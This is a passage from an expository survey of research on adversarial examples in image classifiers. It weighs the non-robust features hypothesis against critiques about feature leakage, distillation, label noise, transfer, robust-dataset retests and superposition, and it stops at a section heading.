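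The Restricted ImageNet scores look more impressive but are harder to interpret. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes in that dataset, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% on test images with the same proportions. Training on either relabelled set would not produce such a network, because "dog" is an uncommon label in both. But if a network happened to be good at recognising dogs, its score would still overstate its overall accuracy. CIFAR-10 avoids this problem because its classes are the same size.

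The effect is well established. Engstrom and colleagues report that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, reproduced it with their own versions of the experiment. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) reports CIFAR-10 accuracy of 77.1% with random labels and 42.8% with fixed ones. In the original random-label experiment, one image in ten kept its correct label by chance. Kumano and colleagues excluded the correct class from their random labels, so those images cannot explain the original result. Ilyas and colleagues also tested their networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, and measured 55% accuracy for the random set and 44% for the fixed-class set. The scores are therefore unlikely to come from tuning to a much-used test set.

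### Robust features in the random set

Engstrom and colleagues use a small example to explain a weakness of the random set. Suppose that a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the shift never changes its sign. When labels are assigned at random, the feature doesn't predict them, and the average of label times feature is 0. The attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards each assigned label, which raises the average to 0.1. A new network can learn the robust feature from this weak correlation and then classify ordinary cats and dogs perfectly.

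With fixed wrong labels, the same leak cannot raise accuracy. A cat labelled "dog" has a feature value of 0.9 after the attack and a label of −1, so the average of label times feature is −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get every ordinary picture wrong. The fixed-class set is therefore the stronger test, even though it gives lower accuracy, because the network must classify pictures correctly despite robust features that all point to the wrong answer.

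Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the leak. He took ten features from a robust linear classifier, whose robustness he could verify exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone, using the random set. It reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure from Ilyas's group is 63.3%. With chance at 10%, the leak could account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The share could be larger, because a deep network can use robust features that a linear classifier cannot.

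Goh's classifier scored 6.81% on the fixed-class set, below chance. He found no leakage there and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy on that set. Engstrom and colleagues call his concern valid and say it was one of their main reasons for building the fixed-class set.

Ilyas's group had run a further check. They graded the network from the fixed-class set twice, once against the correct labels and once against the shifted labels it would give if it had learned from what people see. They then repeated this with a fixed-class set made by attacking an adversarially trained network:

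| Network attacked to make the fixed-class set | Agreement with correct labels | Agreement with shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

Both rows used the same pictures, labels and budget, and only the perturbations differed. With perturbations from a robust network, the new network mostly learned to label cats as "deer". With perturbations from a standard network, it more often learned the correct classes, even though no training picture showed an object that matched its label. This comparison is probably the most convincing part of the study, because it shows how a new network weighs the perturbation against the object in the picture.

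### From test accuracy to the cause of vulnerability

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they respond to patterns in the data that help them label new images. For the fixed-class set, the argument runs as follows:

1. The new network labels unseen photographs correctly far more often than chance, so its training set must have contained patterns that predict the correct labels of ordinary photographs.
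2. Those patterns were not in the original pictures, because there every predictive pattern went with the wrong label. The perturbations must have supplied them.
3. The perturbations were too small to reverse a robust feature, so the patterns they supplied must be non-robust features.
4. An ordinary attack on a standard network produced the perturbations. Such attacks therefore change features that help to classify ordinary photographs, and the standard network relies on those features.
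5. Standard training rewards any predictive feature, so networks will go on learning these features, and attackers will be able to exploit them, unless something in the training discourages it.

The first step is hard to dispute. Leakage matters at the third, and the fixed-class set deals with it. Engstrom and colleagues defend the fourth with the same reply they gave to Goh's contaminated features. They argue that if the perturbations had changed only patterns useless for ordinary photographs, the new network would have failed on those photographs.

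That reply rules out the idea that perturbations contain only useless patterns. A perturbation could still be mostly useless, with a trace of useful signal that a network can learn from 50,000 pictures. Engstrom and colleagues answer that a network would then mainly follow the visible objects, whereas theirs agreed with the correct labels much more often than with the shifted ones. This makes a mere trace unlikely, but it does not show that the useful part of a perturbation is what fooled the first network on each picture. The experiment therefore does not justify going from "attacks change useful features" to "vulnerability is a direct result of useful features". In their later reply, the group says that vulnerability "can arise" from such features, which the results support.

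### The distillation objection

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, challenged the second step by getting a similar result without any perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, which gave it 63.1% test accuracy. He then used it to label the 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its incorrect labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images.

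In an odder version of the experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and then had it label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing with these labels read real digits with 91% accuracy, or 94.5% after he adjusted the brightness statistics of the clothing pictures to match those of the digits.

Wallace explains the result as distillation. Even when all of a trained network's answers are wrong, they contain information about that network, and a new network trained on them can recover roughly what the first one learned. On this view, training on adversarial images is another case of learning from a network's errors, which does not require perturbations.

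The experiments of Ilyas and colleagues do need the perturbations, however. Wallace's labels are the first network's predictions, but the labels in the random set are drawn at random and those in the fixed-class set come from a list of classes, so the first network can influence the data only through the perturbations. Without them, a network trained on the fixed-class set would learn to label every cat a deer. Wallace's results show that labels can carry what a network has learned, and the relabelled sets show that perturbations can too. His pictures also contain robust features, such as background colours, that may have caused the first network's mistakes, so we can learn little about non-robust features in particular from his 49.7%.

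Engstrom and colleagues mostly accept the word "distillation". They reply that if a new network learns the old one's features, and those features work on ordinary photographs, then the old network was using useful features, as they hypothesised. They give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so calls a horse on grass a frog. A new network trained on this mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true.

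Whether this reply succeeds depends on what distillation can transmit. If distillation can also pass on quirks specific to one network, then learning from perturbations is not by itself evidence of useful features.

Some quirks are specific to a network's weights, as in subliminal learning in language models. A model told to love owls writes lists of random-looking numbers, and a copy of the original model trained on those lists starts to prefer owls too. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute the effect largely to meaningless connections in the weights, which would explain why both models must start from the same weights. Adding random noise to the weights of both models made the effect 1.3 to 1.9 times stronger. Such a quirk cannot explain the result with the relabelled images, because networks of several different architectures learned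 from the same set.

Quirks that come from memorised data can also pass between separately initialised networks. Kumano and colleagues trained a two-layer network on pure noise with coin-flip labels, so there was nothing useful to learn. They used it to perturb 10,000 fresh noise images towards random labels, then trained a second network from scratch on the perturbed images. The second network predicted the coin-flip labels of 99% of the first network's training examples, though it had seen none of them. When trained without the perturbations, it got about half right. In a smaller experiment by Wallace, a network memorised 32 random points with random labels, and a second network trained on its adversarial examples recovered 23 of those labels.

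So distillation can pass on patterns that predict nothing beyond the examples a network has memorised. But both of these tests used the first network's own training examples, and no network could have predicted coin-flip labels for new ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had trained on, where a memorised accident would not help. They therefore have the stronger argument on the main question, because although the process is distillation, what it passed on was useful. Wallace is right that learning from wrong labels is not special to adversarial examples, and that our surprise when a network learns from "mislabelled" data is not evidence of anything by itself.

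### How a faint perturbation can outweigh the picture

It may still seem strange that a network learns from a change of two steps per colour value when a whole cat is in view. Kumano and colleagues give a proof for a simple case with two classes, one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular training examples. There, a perturbation towards label t (+1 or −1) is a weighted sum of every training example x_k, each with the sign of its correct label y_k:

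$$\delta=\varepsilon\,t\,\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\left\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

This is essentially the direction that fools every trained network in the proofs of Vardi and colleagues. It looks like noise, but it contains a little of the whole training set. A second network, trained on the relabelled pictures, then classifies a new input z by the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n a_n t_n\,(x_n\cdot z)}{\sum_n a_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f(z)}{\left\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\right\|}$$

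where f is the first network's decision function, t_n is the new label of picture n, and the weights λ and a are positive. The first term comes from the original pictures and the second from the perturbations. If the new labels are random, the pictures pull in different directions and largely cancel out, while the perturbations all agree. With enough examples the second term wins for most inputs, and the new network gives the same answers as the first. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training pictures.

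The proof requires perturbations much smaller than the usual budgets. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, removed this limit and the requirement that examples be nearly perpendicular, but they assumed very wide networks. Their theorem guarantees agreement only for inputs that meet certain conditions, such as lying far enough from the decision boundary. These conditions are easier to meet when the input has more dimensions.

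The cancellation argument works for random labels but not for the fixed-class case, where the original images all bias the network in the same wrong direction. For that case, the earlier of the two papers also assumes that standard networks focus on non-robust features, which is close to the point in dispute. The theory therefore explains the random-label result better, and the evidence for the fixed-class result remains mostly experimental.

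### Learning from perturbations and transfer

On the feature account, perturbations change useful patterns in the photographs, so a type of network that readily learns those patterns should be easy to fool with perturbations made for another network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures and perturbations made on a ResNet-50. They trained each architecture on the fixed-class set and measured its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Separately, they trained each one on the original photographs and counted how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled it.

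Architectures that learned more from the fixed-class set were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. The pattern held when the count included only attacks that produced the exact class the attacker wanted. This stricter count, which Nakkiran suggested, matters because two models giving the same wrong answer is better evidence of a shared feature than a mistake alone.

The correlation comes from only five architectures and one source network, and it might have another cause. Architectures that resemble the ResNet-50 might both learn better from its perturbations and be more vulnerable to them because they process images similarly. Varying the perturbations themselves is a better test. Nakkiran did this by making adversarial examples designed not to transfer, and new networks could not learn to classify ordinary photographs from them. Engstrom and colleagues added this result to their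 plot and found that it fell close to the existing trend. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reproduces the link between transfer and learning.

Nakkiran's examples also count against the simplest form of the distillation objection. They fool the first network, and their labels match its predictions, just as in the original sets. If any large set of images with matching labels were enough to recover a network's features, his set should have worked too. Engstrom and colleagues add that a modest number of labelled points can determine a linear classifier, but not a deep network, which can fit more labels than its training set contains.

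### What the group does not claim

The same examples show that some adversarial examples exploit no useful feature, which Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to deny. They argue that fixing such bugs will not make networks robust as long as the networks also learn useful features that an attacker can reverse.

They also do not claim that the dataset alone is responsible, since some networks may not learn a pattern that is present in the photographs. This is consistent with the evidence that batch norm and gradient descent affect what a network learns.

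"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" rejects the idea that some standard component, such as batch norm, a ResNet design or gradient descent, makes networks fragile whatever the data. Its counterexample is the robust dataset, since networks with all of these components became fairly robust when trained on it. The counterexample applies only to claims about every dataset, so it does not affect the proofs about gradient descent, which concern particular kinds of data. It also leaves open how much of an ordinary network's vulnerability comes from useful features. The 43.7% figure is accuracy on clean photographs, not the share of attacks that depend on useful features.

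## Limits of the non-robust feature account

Since the relabelling experiments, researchers have built attacks that seem to change no useful feature. They have also found that networks trained on the robust dataset are much less robust than they first appeared.

### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran designed an attack to fool one network and no other. An ordinary targeted attack on a network f lowers its loss for the target class t. He added a second term, computed on ten other networks trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights:

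$$\min_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\; L(f,x',t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x',y)$$

The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other ten networks at the correct label y. Suppose the attacker wants f to classify a picture of a dog as an airplane. An ordinary attack might make the picture slightly bluer, because airplane pictures tend to show sky. The other ten networks would also respond to the extra blue, so the second term works against that part of the change. The changes that remain are mostly ones that affect only f.

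All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran tested the altered images on a separate ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-class experiment, in which each image's target and label are both the next class on the list, and trained another new network on the resulting images.

| Attack | Budget | Fools the attacked network | Same wrong label from a new network | After training: agreement with correct labels | After training: agreement with shifted labels |
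|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary | length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

At these perturbation budgets, an attack that avoids the features other networks use still works about 99% of the time. A network that relied on no fragile but useful features might therefore still be easy to fool.

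The 2.5% accuracy is well below the 10% expected by chance. Every visible object in this training set is paired with a wrong label, which is enough to push accuracy below chance. The second term of the attack may lower it further, since it favors changes that make the other ten networks more likely to classify a dog as a dog. A cleaner test uses random target labels, so that the original object doesn't help predict the label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues ran this test in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Training on images from Nakkiran's attack gave 11.3% accuracy on ordinary pictures, close to chance, while training on images from an ordinary attack gave 62.0%.

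Engstrom and colleagues argued that perturbations carry more than a trace of useful signal, because a network trained on the fixed-class set agreed with the correct labels more often than with the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's version, which used the ordinary attack at 8/255, the network agreed with the correct labels 23.7% of the time and with the shifted ones 40.4% of the time. He used a smaller network and a different budget, so this does not refute the original result, but evidently not all such training sets produce more agreement with the correct labels.

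Crawford and colleagues found another difference between the two kinds of adversarial example. They took images altered by up to 16/255 and applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts, which are commonly used on training images. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images from Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to their original label. These adversarial bugs seem to depend on the exact position and value of the pixels, whereas a useful feature of a cat should survive a flip. An attacker who allowed for the random changes in advance might find bugs that survive them.

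### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which, he argued, no predictive pattern is fragile under any reasonable definition. Each picture has the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. Judging a picture by its average brightness gives the right answer even after an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9.

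He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01, half a percent of the range, was enough to change its classification of almost every test picture. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, but became fragile later, while memorising the wrong labels. Pixel noise was also necessary, presumably because it lets the network distinguish a mislabelled white square from the correctly labelled ones. Tanay and Griffin had seen much the same thing in a linear classifier, whose boundary tilted when they trained it on black and white pictures mixed with noise.

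Engstrom and colleagues accept that the squares show overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They also think the squares support their own view that the dataset matters, since the network stays robust when the labels are clean. Both readings are fair, because "the data" can mean the patterns that predict a label or the mistakes in one particular training set. The difference matters in practice because correcting the labels would make the network robust on the squares, but relabelling would not remove a fragile pattern that really does predict "cat".

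Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found wrongly labelled pictures in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also proved that fitting such labels can make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, whatever the network's design. If the pictures fall into small regions, each belonging to a single class, then with enough training pictures every region will contain at least one with the wrong label. A classifier that matches all the training labels must give the wrong answer at that picture, so a small change to any other picture in the region can cause an error.

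In experiments on MNIST, adding random wrong labels raised the error rate under attack much faster than the ordinary error rate. When 15% of the training digits were given random labels, standard training fitted every label, while adversarial training missed 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones. But adversarial training must still have fitted most of the wrong labels, since about 8,100 of MNIST's 60,000 training labels should have been wrong.

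Their work suggests another reason why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Besides the mislabelled pictures, the adversarially trained networks failed to memorise unusual training pictures with correct labels, such as an odd-looking member of a class. They also misclassified test pictures that closely resembled these. Part of the lost accuracy may therefore come from failing to memorise rare cases, rather than from giving up fragile patterns that run through the whole dataset.

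Label errors probably do not account for most of the vulnerability of ordinary networks. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) extended the theorem to any distribution of pictures, but for MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.2, the guarantee requires on the order of 10⁷⁸⁴ training images. Experiments show the effect with 50,000. A sharper theorem of the same generality is impossible, because in many dimensions some classifiers can memorise a huge number of wrong labels and remain robust almost everywhere else. In real networks, a memorised mistake evidently affects answers far from the mislabelled picture, which must result from how the networks learn. Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelling errors do less harm than the same number of random errors.

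*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a related theoretical conclusion. Even when the true function is robust, a model that fits noise without losing ordinary accuracy can become extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples. Overfitting can therefore produce bugs without fragile features, but the squares experiment does not measure how often this happens in a network trained on photographs.

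### How many attacks rely on bugs

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure the mix. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same architecture and the same procedure but different starting weights, and averaged the four sets of class probabilities. If a perturbation fools the attacked network but barely changes this average, they treat it as a bug. Their score is

$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

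where f̃ is the average of the four networks, JS is a standard distance between two sets of probabilities, and ρ is the typical distance between clean pictures of the original class y and the target class t. A score of 0 means that the four networks noticed nothing. A score of 1 means that the altered picture differs from the original as much as a clean picture of the other class would.

The table gives their results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, with a score below 0.10 counted as a bug. The shares are of successful attacks only.

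| Budget | Standard training: robust accuracy | Standard training: share of bugs | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

With standard training, bugs make up most of the successful attacks at the smallest budget and almost none at 8/255. The 64.3% figure depends heavily on the cut-off and would be 23.1% with a cut-off of 0.01. Crawford and colleagues think bugs and feature-based examples probably lie on a continuous scale with no natural cut-off.

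The 0.2% at 8/255 is compatible with Nakkiran's result, in which perturbations within that budget fooled one network 98.6% of the time but did not fool other networks. The 0.2% score describes the perturbations that an ordinary attack happens to find. The attack keeps lowering the loss for the target class for all 100 steps, long after the network's prediction has changed, and with a larger budget it changes more useful features along the way. If a bug makes it possible to fool the network on a picture at 1/255, the same bug can still be used at 8/255. The table therefore supports Ilyas and colleagues about what standard attacks usually do, but it does not estimate how much vulnerability would remain without non-robust features.

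The measure can also count an artifact of the networks as a feature of the data. All five networks share an architecture, a training method and a training set, so the four comparison networks will respond to any quirk common to ResNet-50s. The same goes for weaknesses that come from gradient descent or from memorised training pictures, such as the one Vardi and colleagues exploited in their coin-flip experiments. Comparing several architectures trained on separate sets of photographs would be a stricter test. Conversely, a pattern that does predict the label would count as a bug if only one of the five networks learned it.

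The SAM columns give some reason to think that the distinction is more than a matter of definition. SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights move slightly:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}L(w+v,x,y)\Big]$$

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, except that it applies the worst-case change to the weights instead of the image. Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around bugs rises steeply in every direction they plotted, while the loss around other adversarial examples is about as flat as around ordinary pictures. SAM cut the share of bugs at 1/255 by more than half. But the average per-pixel change needed to alter the features that the networks share was 0.013 of the pixel range, the same as with standard training. Adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

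A training method can remove many bugs and leave the useful features as fragile as before. At perturbations of 5/255 and above, the SAM networks failed as badly as the standard ones. This is good evidence for the group's reply to Nakkiran that fixing bugs won't make a network robust while it still relies on fragile features. Nakkiran's attack suggests that removing fragile features won't make a network robust either while it still has bugs.

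### Usefulness under other training methods

A different challenge accepts that perturbations change predictive patterns but denies that the patterns are "real". In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that learn from unlabelled images:

- Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture and different outputs for different pictures.
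- Masked image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the researchers have added.

They applied all four methods to a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset, then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features to measure how well they predicted the labels. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score for the non-robust features was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for the robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, the non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary training and 0.141 with a diffusion model.

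These scores are low but not zero. Each score is an accuracy divided by the accuracy with the original images. If the original images gave 80% accuracy, a score of 0.307 would mean about 25%, well above the 10% expected by chance.

This comparison favours training on labels, so Li and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. Non-robust features taken from a contrastively trained network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning, but only 18.7% with ordinary training on labels and 10.1% with masked image modelling. By this standard, ordinary training is just as unable to use the non-robust features from contrastive learning, so each method seems to have its own.

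Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Some of this gap comes from the details of the attack. Perturbations made with the full contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler version, which only pushed the network's output for the altered picture away from its output for the original, lowered it to 33.2%. A direct attack on a classifier trained on labels left accuracy at 0.8%.

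Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. They compare these features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with that class. The mark predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the object.

The comparison with a backdoor has an important limit, because a backdoor helps only with pictures that carry its mark, which unaltered photographs lack. Networks trained on the fixed-class set classified unaltered photographs, so the patterns they learned must occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the correct classes there.

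If a pattern fails under another training method, that is also weak evidence that it is unreal, because different methods teach networks to use different patterns. For example, contrastive learning often randomly changes the colours in two copies of each image. This teaches the network to pay less attention to colour, even though yellow is good evidence that a fruit is a lemon. A score that takes the worst result across several methods can also fall but never rise as researchers add more methods.

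The results are evidence against the idea that photographs contain a fixed set of fragile patterns that any accurate learner will pick up. The patterns a network learns depend heavily on what its training rewards. This also limits how well the feature account explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. The explanation works best when the networks learned the same task in the same way.

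A pattern can also predict labels correctly in one set of images and be misleading in another. Mouton and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images reached 59.2% accuracy on PathMNIST, a nine-class set of tissue images, and 81.6% on two-class chest X-rays. Because the target labels were random, some of this accuracy could come from the leakage of robust features that Goh measured. On retinal scans, a standard network was more accurate than an adversarially trained one when the images were clean (82.9% against 72.6%), but less accurate when they had blur, noise or similar damage (27.7% against 60.9%).

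Patterns that vanish when a scanner's settings change may do a hospital more harm than good. But blur and added noise destroy faint detail whether or not it is medically meaningful, so a low score on blurred or noisy images does not show that the detail was an accident of the dataset. Sharp images from a different hospital would be a better test, but Mouton and colleagues had none.

### Entangled features

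Robust and non-robust features may not be two separate kinds. Springer and colleagues found that some non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features capture, and they call the two entangled. To test how far different networks learn the same features, they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test pictures from the internal features of one network and gave them to a second network with standard training. The second network labelled 58.3% of the rebuilt pictures correctly when the first also had standard training, and 79.9% when the first had adversarial training against tiny changes, with a total length of at most 1/16. Accuracy fell again when the limit was larger, reaching 56.3% at a length of 1.

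Springer and colleagues infer that there are many fragile ways to recognise a dog and that each standard network learns its own selection of them, while slightly robust networks learn patterns that most networks share. The 58.3% may have another cause. Pictures rebuilt from a standard network stay close to their random starting image, which usually shows something else, and the second network may be responding to what is left of that starting image.

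Transfer is a better test because it does not involve rebuilt pictures. Targeted adversarial examples made on a standard ResNet-50 mostly failed to produce the intended label in networks of other designs. Examples made on a slightly robust ResNet-50, again with a budget of about 1/16, succeeded far more often. The advantage was small for untargeted attacks. Slight robustness may improve transfer by steering the source network, and therefore the attack, towards patterns that other networks also use.

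If non-robust features are parts of robust ones, nobody can fully separate the two by editing images. For example, an image of a recognisable dog has to show a nose, and a network can learn to rely on the nose's fine texture.

### Retests of the robust dataset

This matters for the robust dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues offered as evidence that changing the data alone can make a network fairly robust. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with per-pixel budgets on CIFAR-10:

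| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 3/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on the new images closes about half of the gap between standard and adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 3/255, but almost none of it at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

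In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) trained four small networks on a robust dataset and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. A simple convolutional network kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that includes one without gradients. VGG-11 dropped from 34.6% to 0.4%. The apparent robustness was due to gradient masking. On images they classified correctly, the networks gave the correct label a probability p so close to 1 that the loss was almost zero. The gradient of the loss shrinks along with 1 − p, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no usable direction. The gradient-free attack avoids this problem, and by itself it reduced the simple network's accuracy to 0.01%.

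Tsilivis and colleagues go too far in describing this as shattering a long-standing claim. They trained for up to 2,000 passes through the data without the random flips and crops that engineers normally use, and Li and colleagues showed that this makes a large difference. For a ResNet-18 and perturbations of total length 0.5, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.2% without flips and crops and 19.5% with them, close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues originally reported at that budget using a weaker attack. The result from Ilyas and colleagues therefore seems roughly correct for ordinary training practice, but the gain in robustness is much smaller than adversarial training gives and disappears as the budget grows. The gain also depends on the training method. After contrastive learning on a robust dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 0.2%.

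Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 on networks trained on the robust dataset. Most attacks changed features that other networks trained on the same pictures also used, so the networks had learned fragile features from a dataset that was supposed to have none. The group also used a network trained on the robust dataset to rebuild the pictures once more. The results looked like the random starting images, much as they do when the source is a standard network, whereas robust features should have produced pictures that looked like the objects named by their labels.

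Entanglement would explain this, because whether a feature is robust depends on the function a network computes as well as on the image. Matching a robust network's features fixes how that network represents an image, but a new network may process the same image differently and learn a non-robust feature that predicts the same label.

The failure could still be the fault of one way of building the dataset. Tsilivis and colleagues tried a more direct one, which treats the training images themselves as the thing to optimise:

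$$\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_D(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here f_D is the model that standard training produces from the dataset D. Retraining a network after every small change to D would be infeasible, so the method uses a formula for the behaviour of infinitely wide networks, which gives the trained model in one calculation. The resulting images look much like the originals. A simple convolutional network trained on the modified CIFAR-10 images had 67.0% accuracy under projected gradient descent, more than twice the 31.5% for the same architecture with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 26.2% for the adversarially trained network.

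Two failures do not prove that no such dataset exists, and both methods relied on gradients to shape the images. Adversarial training also changes the training images, but it computes new perturbations at every step based on what the network has just learned. A fixed dataset stays the same when the network learns a new shortcut, which may be why training on one protects so much less.

The fixed-class experiment does not depend on the robust dataset, so the evidence that attacks change useful features is unaffected. The claim about causes is now the weaker part of the account. At small budgets, the robust dataset is still a counterexample to the claim that some standard component makes networks fragile whatever the data, because a network with the same components was clearly more robust when trained on the changed pictures. At 8/255, the dataset is no longer a counterexample, because a ResNet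 trained on the new pictures fails almost as completely as one trained on the originals.

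## Interference between features stored in too few dimensions

Whether a feature is robust may depend on how a network stores it, as well as on the images. A network can store more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features then overlap, so small changes to many of them can add up to a large error in one. On this account, some adversarial examples exist because the layer has too few dimensions to keep its features separate.

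### Directions that overlap

A layer of a network turns each image into a list of numbers, one per neuron. Many researchers assume that each thing the network has learned to detect, such as fur or a curved edge, corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. In this work a "feature" is anything the network represents in this way, whether or not it predicts the label. If an image contains features with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, the layer's activity h is the sum of their directions v, each multiplied by its strength. Later layers read feature j by measuring how far h extends along v_j. If each direction has length 1, the reading is

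$$v_j\cdot h = a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j)$$

The first term is the correct strength, and the rest is interference. Perpendicular directions do not interfere, but a layer with two neurons has room for only two of them. Three features can share the layer if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but each then overlaps each of the other two by −0.5. A large layer has room for many directions that are almost perpendicular, so their overlaps are small.

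Storing more features than there are dimensions works well on ordinary photographs because each one contains few of the features, so they interfere little. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove the interference that remains.

An attacker can produce combinations of features that photographs never contain. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. Shifting each by 0.05 moves the reading of the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5. This is the same kind of sum as in the linearity argument, with overlaps in place of weights.

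How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on the budget. If no feature may move by more than 0.05, they help a great deal, because shifting the target alone would change its reading by only 0.05. If the budget limits total length, they help less. The 100 shifts together have a length of 0.5, and shifting the target directly by 0.5 would change its reading just as much. The best attack of that length shifts the target by 0.35 and each of the others by 0.035, which moves the reading by 0.71, about 1.4 times as far as the direct shift does.

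The perturbation for such an attack mixes a hundred faint, unrelated patterns, perhaps some brick, some fur and the edge of a wheel. Gorton and Lewis explain that perturbations look like noise because nothing recognisable stands out from the mixture. The "dense mixtures" that Allen-Zhu and Li found in trained networks work in much the same way, but they are avoidable, whereas some overlap is inevitable when features outnumber dimensions.

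### The first toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to show all of this directly. It compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b)$$

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each column of W is one feature's direction. When features are nearly always active, the trained network stores only as many as it has dimensions. As they become sparser, it stores more, first arranging them in pairs that point in opposite directions and then, at higher sparsity, in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

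The researchers then attacked the network with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse features even with unlimited data. However, the inputs have no labels, so an adversarial example here is an input that the network rebuilds badly rather than one it misclassifies.

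Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other theories already explained them. They noted that superposition would predict that robust networks are less accurate, since those networks would have to store fewer features. In a brief experiment, adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations with 80% of the input's norm.

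### Changing superposition and changing robustness

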